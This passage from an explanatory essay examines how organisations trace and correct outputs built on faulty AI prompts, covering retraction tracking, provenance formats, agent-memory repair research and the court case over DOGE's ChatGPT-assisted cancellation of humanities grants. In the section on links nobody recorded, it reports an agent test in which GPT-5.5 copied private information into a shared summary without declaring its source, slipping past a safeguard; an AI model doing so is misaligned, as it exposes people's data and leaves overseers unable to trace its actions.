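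Cochrane can trace a retracted study to the reviews that included it, because each review lists its included studies and Cochrane controls the whole collection. It therefore does not have to rely on review authors noticing the retraction. The notice triggers the tracing, but someone still has to reassess each affected review.

### When the reader is an AI model

People increasingly ask AI models to find and summarise research, so a notice may now have to reach a model before it reaches a reader. A model that cannot search the web can rely only on its training. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three such models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers and asked whether each had been retracted. All the retractions predated October 2023, early enough for the models to have learned of them. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B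 wrongly answered no for 82% of the retracted papers, Google's Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 for 88%.

The models identified some retractions, and tended to identify the same ones, so they had some information about which papers had been retracted. However, the reasons they gave were usually wrong. The prompt may have made the results worse, because it told the models to answer about each paper "from its title and abstract". The models often replied only that the text did not mention a retraction. Asking what they remembered about the paper might have worked better.

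In Thelwall's test, the models wrongly called about 0.1% of unretracted articles retracted when given the full text. False alarms were much more common when Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, 50 of them retracted papers by the anaesthesiologist Joachim Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted ones, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They wrongly flagged only about 4.5% of papers by other authors named Boldt, so they may have been judging papers partly by their author's reputation.

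Asking ChatGPT directly about a retraction is also an easier test than ordinary use, because most users don't ask and the model has to raise the retraction itself. In an earlier study, Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT evaluate 217 retracted or otherwise questionable articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns.

Access to the web helps, though not reliably. Labenbacher and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). For each of 15 retracted articles, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant papers and a summary of the article, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for 8 articles, the best result, and Claude did so for 7. The three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus,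 did so for none. SciSpace also included the retracted article in its overview without a warning in 8 of the 15 cases.

In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay looked at why such tools fail by testing them on a 2020 paper whose retraction had attracted almost no discussion. The "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini searched the general web, found a Retraction Watch post and mentioned the retraction. Two academic tools, Ai2 Scholar QA and Primo Research Assistant, summarised the paper without a warning. Another, Undermind, mentioned the retraction, and Tay found that it usually did so when the paper's title in its records included "RETRACTED".

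Tay also gave ChatGPT and Gemini a PDF of the paper with "RETRACTED" printed in large letters across the pages. Both summarised it without a warning and, although they could search the web, did not check whether it had been retracted. Tay recommends that such tools extract the DOI from each uploaded file, look it up in the Retraction Watch Database and warn the user if the paper has been retracted.

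Developers have released much stronger models since these tests, so the error rates may be out of date. The cause that Tay identified is less likely to disappear by itself. A tool can retrieve a correctly labelled paper and still leave the label out of its answer, so a person who reads only the answer will not see it. Tay suggests looking up the DOI with ordinary software, which does not depend on a model to check.

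### OpenAI's three withdrawn preprints

OpenAI's withdrawal of three mathematics papers shows how well a notice can work in easier conditions. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, covering results on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

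The three papers shared one faulty step. The sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI put a notice on each paper explaining the gap. Retraction Watch reported that it also revised 14 other manuscripts, and that the changes included repairing proofs, clarifying what depended on what, and correcting an obsolete citation. Those revisions may have been unrelated to the sign error. The mathematician Alex Townsend was not surprised that one error had affected three papers, and expected people to find more errors.

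OpenAI had several advantages over a journal. It had written and published all three papers and kept them in one public repository, and a mathematical paper normally states which earlier results it uses. It also acted within a day, before many outsiders could have built on the results. A journal that retracts a five-year-old clinical trial has only one of these advantages, which is that later papers cite the work they use.

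### What carries over to prompts

A prompt rarely has anything like a DOI, and copies that developers have pasted elsewhere and edited may no longer have the original name or version number. Someone with such a copy can't easily tell whether a notice about "version 7" applies to it. Quoting the faulty words would help, since people could then search their own files for them. Anthropic did this when it published the exact text of its length limit.

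A chatbot's reply or a piece of code also does not normally identify the system prompt the model was following, whereas a scientific paper lists its sources. In the invented complaints example, the company could announce on its website that version 7 had wrongly closed complaints without an order number. But a customer with a closed complaint could not tell which version had handled it, and might not even know that a model had. The planners who used the weekly reports would be in a similar position. A more useful notice would describe what people can recognise, such as "complaints without an order number that we closed between these dates".

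Only about one in twenty passages citing a retracted paper acknowledged the retraction, even though papers have permanent identifiers, reference lists and a shared database of retractions. A notice about a prompt on a public web page would probably achieve less. Withdrawn software and datasets are in some ways closer to prompts, because people copy them directly into their own work.

Unlike journals, AI companies can contact many of their users directly. Anthropic could reset the usage limits of every Claude Code subscriber, so it could presumably also show a message to those whose sessions ran between 16 and 20 April. Like an alert in a reference manager, the message would reach users without their having to read a company blog. It would still miss a user's colleague who had since copied the code into another project.

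## The case for recording what each output was built from

A notice works only if users see it and can tell whether it applies to them. With tracing, the organisation itself finds what the flaw affected, as Cochrane did for its reviews. Software could store a provenance record with every AI output, so that the organisation could trace a faulty instruction, link by link, to everything built on it.

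The complaints company could find its 200,000 exposed results by date alone because only one version of its prompt was live at a time. During a gradual release, like those Anthropic now plans for riskier prompt changes, some users have the new prompt while others still have the old one. The date of an output then doesn't show which prompt produced it, but a stored version number does.

### Where the idea comes from

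Jon Doyle addressed this problem in 1979 with the truth maintenance system, a program that stores each conclusion along with the reasons for it. When a reason fails, the program finds the conclusions that relied on it and withdraws any that have no other valid reason. It also has to guard against circular support. If a report and a plan cite each other, each still appears to have a reason after their only other source has been withdrawn.

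Johan de Kleer's 1986 version recorded the sets of assumptions from which each conclusion follows. Each of these is a support set, a group of sources that is enough by itself to justify an item. If a shop manager can conclude from either phone logs or till receipts alone that Monday is the busiest day, the logs and the receipts are separate support sets, and the conclusion still stands if the logs prove faulty. If the manager needed both, they form a single support set, and losing either one undoes the conclusion. An item stands as long as at least one of its support sets contains no withdrawn source.

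Databases use the same principle for stored query results. If someone corrects one sale in Spain, a database that stores total sales by region can update the Spanish total without recalculating the others. This technique, called incremental view maintenance, works well because a total follows exactly from its inputs, whereas a language model asked to redo a summary may write a different or worse one.

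The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a common vocabulary for such links, PROV, in 2013. It has three basic terms:

- An entity is a thing, such as a document or a dataset.
- An activity is something that happens over time, using some entities and producing others.
- An agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility for an activity, which may be a person, an organisation or a program.

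In the complaints example, the entities are version 7, a customer's message and the model's result. Sorting the message is an activity, and the company is the responsible agent. PROV gives different programs a common way to describe how these are linked, but it has no procedure for correcting what was produced from a faulty entity.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what AI agents do, stresses that a link between two items can mean either that one influenced the other or that one is evidence for the other. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without being a good reason for it. Tracing a flaw requires both kinds of link, influence to find how far the flaw could have spread and evidence to decide which of the affected items can stay.

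### What a usable record contains

A prompt's name is not enough to identify it. The company's prompt might have kept the name "complaint-sorter" from version 1 to version 8, so the name alone would not be enough to separate the flawed results from the sound ones. Software also assembles most prompts from several pieces. A coding agent may combine the tool's system prompt, descriptions of its tools, the project's instruction file and the user's request. The length limit in Claude Code did harm in combination with other changes, so the version number of one piece may not identify the problem.

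A more reliable method is to store a hash of the full assembled prompt. A hash is a short code that software calculates from text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even a comma gives a different one. Nobody can recover the text from its hash, so the company must also keep one copy of each prompt it has used.

The company should hash each piece of the prompt separately, as well as the full prompt. Each prompt in the example includes a different customer's message, so nearly all 200,000 full-prompt hashes would differ, and the company could not use them to group outputs by version. With a hash for each piece, it could find every output whose prompt included version 7, whatever else the prompt contained.

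A prompt registry stores numbered versions of prompts, but a version number helps with tracing only if the application writes it into each output's record. The number identifies only the registered text, not what the software adds to it at runtime. Developers who paste the prompt into another program bypass the registry.

A record needs several other fields. The table compares them with two published formats, one for AI-written code and one for logging calls to AI models.

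| Field | Use in tracing | Agent Trace 0.1.0 | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction version | Finds outputs made with the flawed text | No field, but an optional link to a prompt | Prompt name, and the full text if the developer opts in, but no version or hash |
| Model version | Separates the instruction's effects from the model's | Optional | Recommended |
| Inputs | Allow a re-run | Only through an optional link to the conversation | Opt-in |
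| Settings, such as how much randomness the model uses | Allow a closer re-run | No field | Recommended |
| Time | Matches outputs to the period of the flaw | Required | Included in each log entry |
| Output identifier | Connects the record to the output | File and line numbers, with an optional hash of the lines | Recommended |
| Later uses | Finds derived artifacts | No field | No dedicated field |

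### What current formats capture

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for recording which lines of a program an AI model wrote. Cursor makes an AI code editor, but it designed the format for competing tools to use too. The required "version" field holds the version of Agent Trace itself. Developers can add an instruction version in a free-form metadata section, but other companies' tools would not be built to look for it there.

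Even so, Agent Trace records could have helped with the length limit in Claude Code. The format has optional fields for the coding tool's name and version, and Anthropic published the version that contained the fix, so a customer with these records could have listed the lines that earlier versions wrote from 16 to 20 April. The format also has a field for the saved state of the project. Developers who keep their CLAUDE.md file in the same repository can use it to look up what the file contained at the time.

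These fields are optional, however. Cursor's example of a minimal valid record lists only a file, a range of lines, the time and the fact that AI wrote those lines. The format also doesn't specify how tools should store records or what should happen to them when developers merge or rearrange their changes. A hash of the lines can help find moved code, but it no longer matches once someone edits the code.

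OpenTelemetry is an open project that publishes common formats for logging what software does. Its *Gen AI* list of fields for AI systems includes the exact model that answered, the settings, an identifier for the response and any documents the system retrieved. The list has a field for a prompt's name but none for its version or hash. Another field records an AI agent's version, which would identify the prompt if the developer changed that number with every prompt edit. The project has since moved these fields to a separate repository for AI systems.

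Developers can also record the full system prompt. This is better for tracing than a version number because the company can search its logs for the faulty sentence, including in copies that someone pasted and renamed. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises tools not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default. A company that keeps the defaults will therefore know which model produced an output and when, but not which instructions the model followed.

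Both formats can identify an exposed output if the developer has filled in the right optional fields. Neither has a standard field for where an output went next, so the company would have to record separately that a weekly report counted a particular complaint. They also have no field for support sets.

### Following a correction step by step

Once the records exist, the procedure has six steps:

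1. Mark the flawed version as defective.
2. Collect its descendants, meaning every output made with that version, everything built from those outputs, and so on until the links run out.
3. Withhold them, so that people and programs stop relying on them during the review.
4. Release any item with a support set that contains no withheld item. Repeat this until no more items qualify, because releasing one item may justify another.
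5. Rebuild the remaining items with the corrected instruction, starting with those closest to the flawed version.
6. Check each rebuilt item and republish only those that pass. The rest stay withheld.

Withholding everything before testing for other support prevents items from being restored through circular reasoning. A report and a plan that cite only each other both stay withheld, because each one's only support is also withheld.

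An organisation could skip the fourth step and rebuild everything, but that can destroy sound work. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example. One project has a completed implementation, another has an audit receipt, and a joint release needs both. The receipt then turns out to be invalid. An agent that updates only the receipt gets every later decision right. An agent that resets both projects also gets the audit and the release right, but it needlessly repeats the implementation in half of the cases. This adds a loss of 1/8, on a scale where 1 means getting every decision wrong.

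### The complaints example, traced

Suppose the complaints company kept full records. It marks version 7 as defective and follows the links to 205,007 items: 200,000 sorting results, six weekly reports, the staffing plan and 5,000 training examples. To withhold them, it can put warnings on the reports and the plan and take the training examples out of the queue. It might only flag the complaints, since freezing all 200,000 would delay customers whose complaints the model had sorted correctly.

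The next test is whether a result has other support. The faulty line concerned complaints without an order number, but 180,000 complaints did have one. For these, the customer's message and the rest of version 7 justify the result on their own. The company can find them with a single database query, but it should also check a sample, because a line in a prompt can affect cases it does not mention.

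That leaves 20,000 closed complaints. Some were rightly closed as spam, but the company can release these immediately only if it recorded spam as a separate reason at the time. Otherwise a person or version 8 has to review the messages again.

The staffing plan rests on the weekly reports and on an independent survey of customers. If the survey alone justifies the number of staff in the plan, it is a separate support set and the plan stands, even though all six reports are still withheld. If the planners took the number of complaints from the reports and the languages customers speak from the survey, they needed both and the plan has to wait. A link from the reports to the plan would look the same in either case, so someone has to record which sources were sufficient alone. The survey must also be independent of the flaw. If the company chose whom to survey from complaints that version 7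 had left open, the survey also depends on flawed output.

The company re-sorts the 20,000 complaints with version 8, then recalculates the reports. If it picked the 5,000 training examples at random, about 500 of them came from complaints without an order number and need replacing. In total it rebuilds about 20,500 items, a tenth of those it first collected. This assumes that re-sorting works and that no model has yet trained on the 5,000 examples.

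### A test of automatic repair

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes software that carries out a similar procedure on an AI agent's memory. Agents save summaries, tool results and reusable procedures for later tasks, and these can outlast the information they were based on. The researchers tested the software on two collections of agent tasks, ToolBench and MemoryArena, by deleting sources, correcting them and changing tool interfaces.

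Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available for use after such a change, and at least 92% of the agents' later actions still relied on outdated information. MemoRepair reduced both figures to zero, but it withdraws every affected item before repairing anything, and deleting all of them would also give zero. The result also assumes a complete set of links.

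A better measure of success is how many items returned to use. After a correction, MemoRepair rebuilt and republished 45.1% of the items it considered repairable on ToolBench and 33.1% on MemoryArena. After a deletion on MemoryArena, it republished only 5.1%, mostly because the affected items could not be rebuilt without the deleted source. Attempting every possible repair raised these figures only slightly, to 48.8%, 35.6% and 5.5%. In these tests, following the links stopped agents from using outdated items, but more than half of the items stayed out of use.

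MemoRepair did this with 57% to 76% of the work needed to attempt every repair. It assigns each item a value *w* and an amount of repair work *c*, then chooses the set of items with the highest total of *w* − λ*c*. A higher λ gives more weight to the repair work, so MemoRepair attempts every repair it can when λ is zero and none when λ is very high. It can choose an item only if it also chooses the affected items needed to rebuild it.

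This rule matters because some repairs are worthwhile only as part of a group. Suppose, with invented numbers and λ set to 1, that re-sorting a batch of complaints is worth 2 and costs 5, a net loss of 3, while a report that needs the batch is worth 9 and costs 1, a net gain of 8. Together they gain 5, so the company should do both. Software that judged each repair separately might reject the batch and lose the report. MemoRepair finds the best combination exactly, using a standard method for dividing networks. In the ToolBench correction test, a simpler method that ranked items by value relative to cost republished 41.2% of them and cost more than MemoRepair.

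Zhao and colleagues also tested the withholding and checking steps. Repairing items while they stayed in use took about half as long as withholding them during repair, but agents could keep using outdated items. Checking only that a rebuilt item had the right format passed 88.6% of the items that should have failed, and checking only that it worked on test tasks passed 29.8%. The full set of checks passed none of them. An item can still pass every check and be wrong in an untested situation.

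These results come from changes that each affected tens of items at most. A flawed system prompt is linked to every output it helped produce, so one correction could affect hundreds of thousands of outputs. Following the links would still be easy at that scale, but withdrawing all the outputs at once might shut down the service.

### Different treatment for beliefs, summaries and actions

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's beliefs, records and actions differently because an organisation cannot undo some actions. Suppose an agent concludes from a faulty lookup that order 841 qualifies for a refund. When someone corrects the lookup, MemTX revokes that conclusion and any other beliefs based on it. It quarantines summaries and customer profiles that included the conclusion, so that the agent can rebuild them from their remaining sources. If the agent has already paid the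 refund, MemTX logs it as an action that needs compensating or, if nobody can reverse it, as a "leaked" effect.

Compensation in MemTX is only a log entry, and someone still has to carry it out. Developers also have to label each tool as reversible or irreversible in advance, even though whether an action can be reversed may change over time. A refund, for example, may be easy to cancel only until the bank settles it. Partly for these reasons, MemTX is also designed to prevent bad actions, by blocking irreversible tools while the agent is still working from unconfirmed notes.

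Li and colleagues tested MemTX and eight other methods on 24 simulated refund cases, using five language models. Only MemTX avoided irreversible actions based on wrong values with all five models. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the method that came closest to MemTX in the main tests led to such actions in a quarter of the cases. The researchers wrote the tests to include the kinds of failure that MemTX addresses, so its advantage would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

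Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, keep every record and change only its status. An item can have one of four validity states:

- Active items can support current answers.
- Items that need verification rest on evidence that has changed. The agent can still use them, but they rank lower in its searches.
- Historical-only items are mainly for questions about the past.
- Superseded items state something that newer evidence has replaced.

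For example, an agent notes that a hotel has rooms, concludes that the hotel suits the user's trip, and decides to book it. The hotel then sells out. The note becomes superseded, the conclusion needs verification, and the decision becomes historical-only. Preserving old records helped in PACMI's tests, where PACMI answered all the questions about the past correctly and a rival method that rewrote memories in place got only 42% right.

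Overall, PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions and the best rival made 29. Less than half of that gain came from following links. Switching off link-following raised PACMI's errors from 3 to 11, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Switching off a separate check for outdated assumptions in the user's question raised errors far more.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test was limited. They supplied the links themselves, whereas a real system would have to find them. Each case had only six memories, and the chain of affected items always had the same shape, so the agent usually saw the new evidence whether or not it followed the links. The test also could not show whether PACMI withdraws too much. The language model that graded the answers came from the same family as the one that wrote them.

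The three systems would treat the staffing plan in the complaints example differently.

| System | Treatment of items built on a withdrawn source | Result for the staffing plan |
|---|---|---|
| MemoRepair | Withdraws them all, then rebuilds what it can | Withdrawn, then rebuilt if the survey is enough |
| MemTX | Revokes beliefs, quarantines summaries, logs actions | Revoked if stored as a belief, or quarantined if stored as a summary |
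| PACMI | Keeps them with a lower validity state | Historical-only, despite the survey |

None of them first checks whether the survey already justifies the plan, as de Kleer's method would. PACMI applies the most severe state that any link leads to. This hardly matters for a short summary, which a model can rewrite in seconds, but it matters more for a plan that managers spent a month negotiating.

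### Storage and privacy

OpenTelemetry doesn't record prompts by default, mainly because they are often large and may contain sensitive information. Size is the easier problem to solve. If version 7 takes up 10 kilobytes, storing it with each of the 200,000 results would take 2 gigabytes, but storing one shared copy, plus a 32-byte hash for each result, would take about 6.4 megabytes. For live systems with a lot of data, OpenTelemetry similarly recommends storing the text elsewhere and logging only a reference to it. Its document still lists a common format for these references as unfinished work, so companies may each invent their own.

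Privacy is a smaller obstacle to finding exposed outputs than to rebuilding them. A hash of version 7 contains no information about the customer whose complaint the model sorted, so the company could keep it for years. But the company needs the customer's message to sort the complaint again. It probably has the message, since it has to answer complaints, and the provenance record can refer to the message by number without copying it. Once the customer's data is deleted, the record would still show that a flawed version handled the case, but nobody could sort the complaint again.

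AI providers are in a weaker position, because they keep many conversations only briefly or not at all. A provider could send a version code for its own instructions with every answer. Customers would store the codes, and the provider could later announce which ones were affected without having kept any conversations. Notices would be much more precise, but only for customers who had saved the codes.

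Records are also less useful if people can change them afterwards. Wang and colleagues found few reports of records designed to reveal tampering in the work they surveyed. An organisation may not need this protection if it uses its records only for its own repairs, but a customer or court relying on them to find out what happened has more reason to want it.

### Links that nobody wrote down

If a link is missing, tracing cannot find the item it leads to and may also miss everything built from that item. Zhao and colleagues measured this by deleting links at random before running MemoRepair. With 1% of the links gone, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and with 5% gone, 61.8% did.

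These losses are roughly what we would expect if each item could be reached only through an unbroken chain of 19 links, since 0.99^19 is about 0.83. Shorter chains are safer. In the complaints case, a training example is only two links from version 7, so losing 1% of the links would hide about 2% of the examples. The danger is greater for organisations whose AI systems keep building on one another's work.

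Links also go missing when an agent copies something without noting where it came from. In one group of MemTX's tests, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every method failed all of these cases with every model. MemTX can block such a summary if the agent declares its source, but GPT-5.5 copied the text without declaring it. Ordinary software can log which files and messages a model received, which avoids relying on the model to report its sources truthfully. The log would include items the model received but did not use, so it would lead to some unnecessary repairs. It would also miss text that a person copied by hand or that someone outside the organisation took.

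The best time to record an output's sources is when someone creates it, because the sources are then in view. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a memory system called Tether to do this. They simulated long conversations in which an assistant checks and publishes software and other items. A library might pass its check because it uses a sound model, which has a valid signing key. Much later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked but doesn't name the library. Tether stores what each check depended on, and an assistant using it published 0.3% of the items that had become unsafe in this way. An assistant whose memory held the same facts without those links published 62%.

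That result applies when the user states the dependencies in the same conversation as the check. In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues had the user mention some of them in a separate conversation. The share of unsafe items that the assistant published rose to 9.4% when the user had mentioned them earlier and to 22.1% when the user mentioned them afterwards. Nearly all the errors came from missing links. The assistant published 40 of 81 unsafe items where a link was missing, compared with 1 of 370 where Tether had recorded the whole chain.

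Taotao Cai of the University of Southern Queensland co-authored the papers on PACMI, MemTX and Tether, so their evidence is not fully independent. But MemoRepair comes from a different group and depends on complete links in the same way.

Wang and colleagues also tried a much cruder method that ignores the links and treats every earlier check as doubtful as soon as anything fails. In the test with separate conversations, the assistant using this method published none of the 451 unsafe items, but it needed about 40% more checks than with Tether. They conclude that when links may be missing, an agent that must not release a single unsafe item should check everything again.

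## The case for reopening every affected decision

People also tend to demand a full recheck when a faulty rule has decided their own cases. Claimants argue that the organisation that used the rule should find everyone affected and reopen their cases without waiting for them to ask. The organisation knows when the rule applied and holds the files, while a person who was refused usually knows only the result.

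An organisation can reopen a decision by undoing it, which puts the person back where they were, or by redoing it under a sound rule. Undoing is quicker because nobody has to work out the right answer, but it also reverses decisions that happened to be right. In May 2026 a US court ordered the government to undo more than 1,400 decisions that officials had made partly by asking ChatGPT a one-line question.

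### How ChatGPT screened humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and documentaries. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grantees sued. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest account, and draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

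In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). His orders did not define the term, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection to DEI and related subjects. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending, took over the review. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before.

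Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated N/A. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), the rest of the prompt covered only the form of the answer, which had to begin with "Yes." or "No.", add a brief explanation, stay under 120 characters, and avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it.

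Some of the answers in the court record contain the forbidden phrases. Either ChatGPT did not follow that line or Fox used more than one version of the prompt, and the published documents do not show which.

Fox then built a spreadsheet with a yes-or-no column for DEI and another headed "DEI Rationale". If staff had already rated a grant as a risk, the second column recorded that NEH had identified DEI involvement. Otherwise it contained ChatGPT's explanation, word for word.

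Accounts of the case give different totals, partly because they count different things:

| Number of grants | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1,162 | Grants rated N/A by staff, which Fox put to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Grants marked as DEI in the combined spreadsheet, by either ChatGPT or NEH staff |
| About 400 | Grants from the Biden years that neither had marked as DEI |
| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's lists for cancellation |
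| More than 1,400 | Grants cancelled |
| About 40 | Grants from the Biden years that DOGE spared |

The court documents do not give the number of times ChatGPT answered yes. The 1,057 is a different figure, though McMahon gives it straight after a series of ChatGPT's answers. If all of the roughly 400 unmarked grants were among the 1,162, ChatGPT answered yes about 760 times, and the other 300 or so of the 1,057 came from staff ratings.

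Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that some of the rationales showed no connection with DEI and that those projects should continue. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected this. Fox sent the cancellation letters from an email address outside the agency and typed McDonald's name at the bottom.

### Defects in the prompt

The words "at all" set a very low bar, and a short description of almost any humanities project mentions culture, history or a group of people. ChatGPT marked a museum's whale skeleton exhibition as DEI because the museum wanted the exhibition to be "inclusive". It also marked the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes.

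ChatGPT also treated similar projects differently. It answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because the project recognised their contributions. It answered no for a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas, explaining that the programme "focuses on veterans". Fox testified that he had done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's idea of DEI would not discriminate by race.

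McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and produced reasons to fit. That is plausible but untested, since nobody gave the model the same descriptions with a neutral question. The missing definition and the low bar could explain most of these answers on their own.

A better prompt would probably have saved few grants. Fox and Cavanaugh then reviewed the grants that nobody had marked as DEI, and they cancelled those too unless they seemed to fit the new administration's priorities. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list to keep, so the 40 or so grants they kept must have come from the 400 unmarked ones. Even a grant that got a "No" from ChatGPT therefore had only about a one in ten chance of being kept.

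### Why the judge did not check each grant

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. The government had violated the First Amendment by penalising grantees for viewpoints it disliked and for their association with the previous administration. It had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose grants. And Congress had given DOGE no authority over the agency's grants.

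None of these grounds depends on ChatGPT having made a mistake. One cancelled grant would have funded a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an 1873 attack on Black Americans. Fox testified that ChatGPT had labelled the grant correctly, because the film focused on a specific race. In McMahon's view, cancelling a grant for a reason like that was as unlawful as cancelling the one for the whale exhibition. The quality of ChatGPT's answers mattered mainly to a fallback argument, in which she held that the link between the labels and the government's stated aims was too weak to pass even the most lenient equal protection test.

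The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination and that its answers were only an "intermediary step". McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers as its own. The government could not identify a single case where Fox had read ChatGPT's rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. An organisation that acts on a model's answers therefore cannot treat the model as a separate decision-maker, at least if it is a government body bound by the US Constitution.

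The government also wanted the court to examine each grant to see whether its label was accurate. McMahon refused because the same unlawful process had produced every cancellation. In the terms of the complaints example, she did not need to separate damaged outputs from exposed ones.

The case for undoing every result is strongest when the organisation had no right to use the rule at all, and it does not extend to every faulty prompt. The complaints company is entitled to sort its own mail, and version 7 was wrong only about complaints without an order number. The grants case is no reason to undo the 180,000 results for complaints that had one as well.

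### What a complete list made possible

The plaintiffs did not have the spreadsheets at first. The government gave the court 27 documents as its full record of the decision, and none mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to produce the rest, and it produced about 3,700 more documents, including the prompt, the answers and the lists of grants.

With these records, the court could treat the grantees as a group. It certified a class action on behalf of grantees outside the three scholarly associations, and defined one subgroup as those whose grants the government had marked as "DEI". The spreadsheet showed who had received that label, so nobody had to argue about what it meant. The order covers every grant in a named exhibit, whether or not the person whose grant DOGE cancelled had sued or heard of the prompt. It also requires the government to send each affected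 recipient written notice of the ruling.

The list also let outsiders judge the process. Anyone can compare the two veterans' projects and see that they were treated differently. No single grantee could have seen this from their own form letter, which cited the President's agenda and did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

Officials had also used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their messages had disappeared. The plaintiffs asked the court to penalise the government for this, but McMahon declined because the surviving emails and spreadsheets had already proved the case. Even so, records this good are probably unusual. Fox kept one row per grant because he was building a list of grants to cancel, but a customer service system might keep only the reply.

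### What the grantees have received

The order requires the government to withdraw the cancellation letters, treat them as having no legal effect, and not redirect the money because of them. McMahon added that nothing in the order required immediate payment or settled whether a grantee had a contractual right to money. The Authors Guild described the order more broadly, announcing that the government had to "restore all affected grants".

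US courts often treat cancelling an unlawful decision and ordering payment as separate questions. In August 2026 a federal appeals court blocked the Trump administration's mass freeze of Biden-era grants but held that it could not force agencies to pay them out (Guillén 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

The NEH published its procedure on 17 June 2026. Grantees have to apply for reinstatement, although the ruling declared the cancellations void. According to NEH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026), they must confirm that they want to continue and can finish the project, then wait for a revised award notice before drawing money. The agency warned that processing could take several months because it had many awards and few staff. It asked for replies within 30 days but accepted forms until 30 November 2026 without an extension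 request. After that date it may close the award of anyone who has not responded.

Reinstated grantees get a three-month restart period, plus additional time that depends on how much they had left in April 2025. Those with four months or less remaining get seven months in total. Grantees can claim eligible costs from the period when the grant was cancelled, but NEH will provide no extra funding to make up for the interruption. NEH's *Award Reinstatement Instructions* (2026) exclude awards that were still pending or on offer in April 2025, so some people affected by the cancellations cannot apply at all.

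The guidance does not mention a government appeal or give figures for awards reinstated or money paid. ACLS, the council that led one of the lawsuits, has pursued a separate appeal over the agency's closed offices and programmes, which the May ruling did not cover.

Reinstating a grant restores money more easily than time. Elizabeth Kadetsky, one of the plaintiffs, said the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had required her to take a year's leave from her university to write her book. Another plaintiff, Lee Jasperse, lost a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society that depended on NEH funding. The agency now lets individual grantees spread their work over up to 24 months, with breaks, but it cannot make a university give them a second year of leave.

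### Veterans Affairs: a public prompt but no reliable list

DOGE also used a language model in 2025 to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for US veterans. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and published the prompts. In them, DOGE instructed the model to label contracts "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation, if they did not directly support patient care or if VA staff could do the work. The model had no information about what those staff could do, and it received only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. It also misread contract values, listing around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth only thousands.

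The VA said its own staff had reviewed each contract before deciding. This is a stronger defence than the government had in the grants case, and ProPublica's figures are compatible with it. The model labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", and reporters could confirm that the department had cancelled about two dozen of them by June 2025. If the department cancelled many more contracts than those two dozen, people may have made most of the choices on other grounds.

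Nobody outside the VA could check how often staff disagreed with the model. Democratic members of Congress complained that the department had not given them an accurate list of the contracts it had cancelled. With a full list, they could have compared the model's labels with the final decisions and asked whether hospitals had lost services they needed. In the grants case, the prompt became strong evidence because each of the model's answers could be matched to a decision. The VA prompt was also public, but without the decisions it showed only how the model might have gone wrong.

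### Two earlier systems: Michigan and Australia

Governments reopened automated decisions on a much larger scale before language models came into use. In the two best-known cases, programmers had written the flawed rule into ordinary software.

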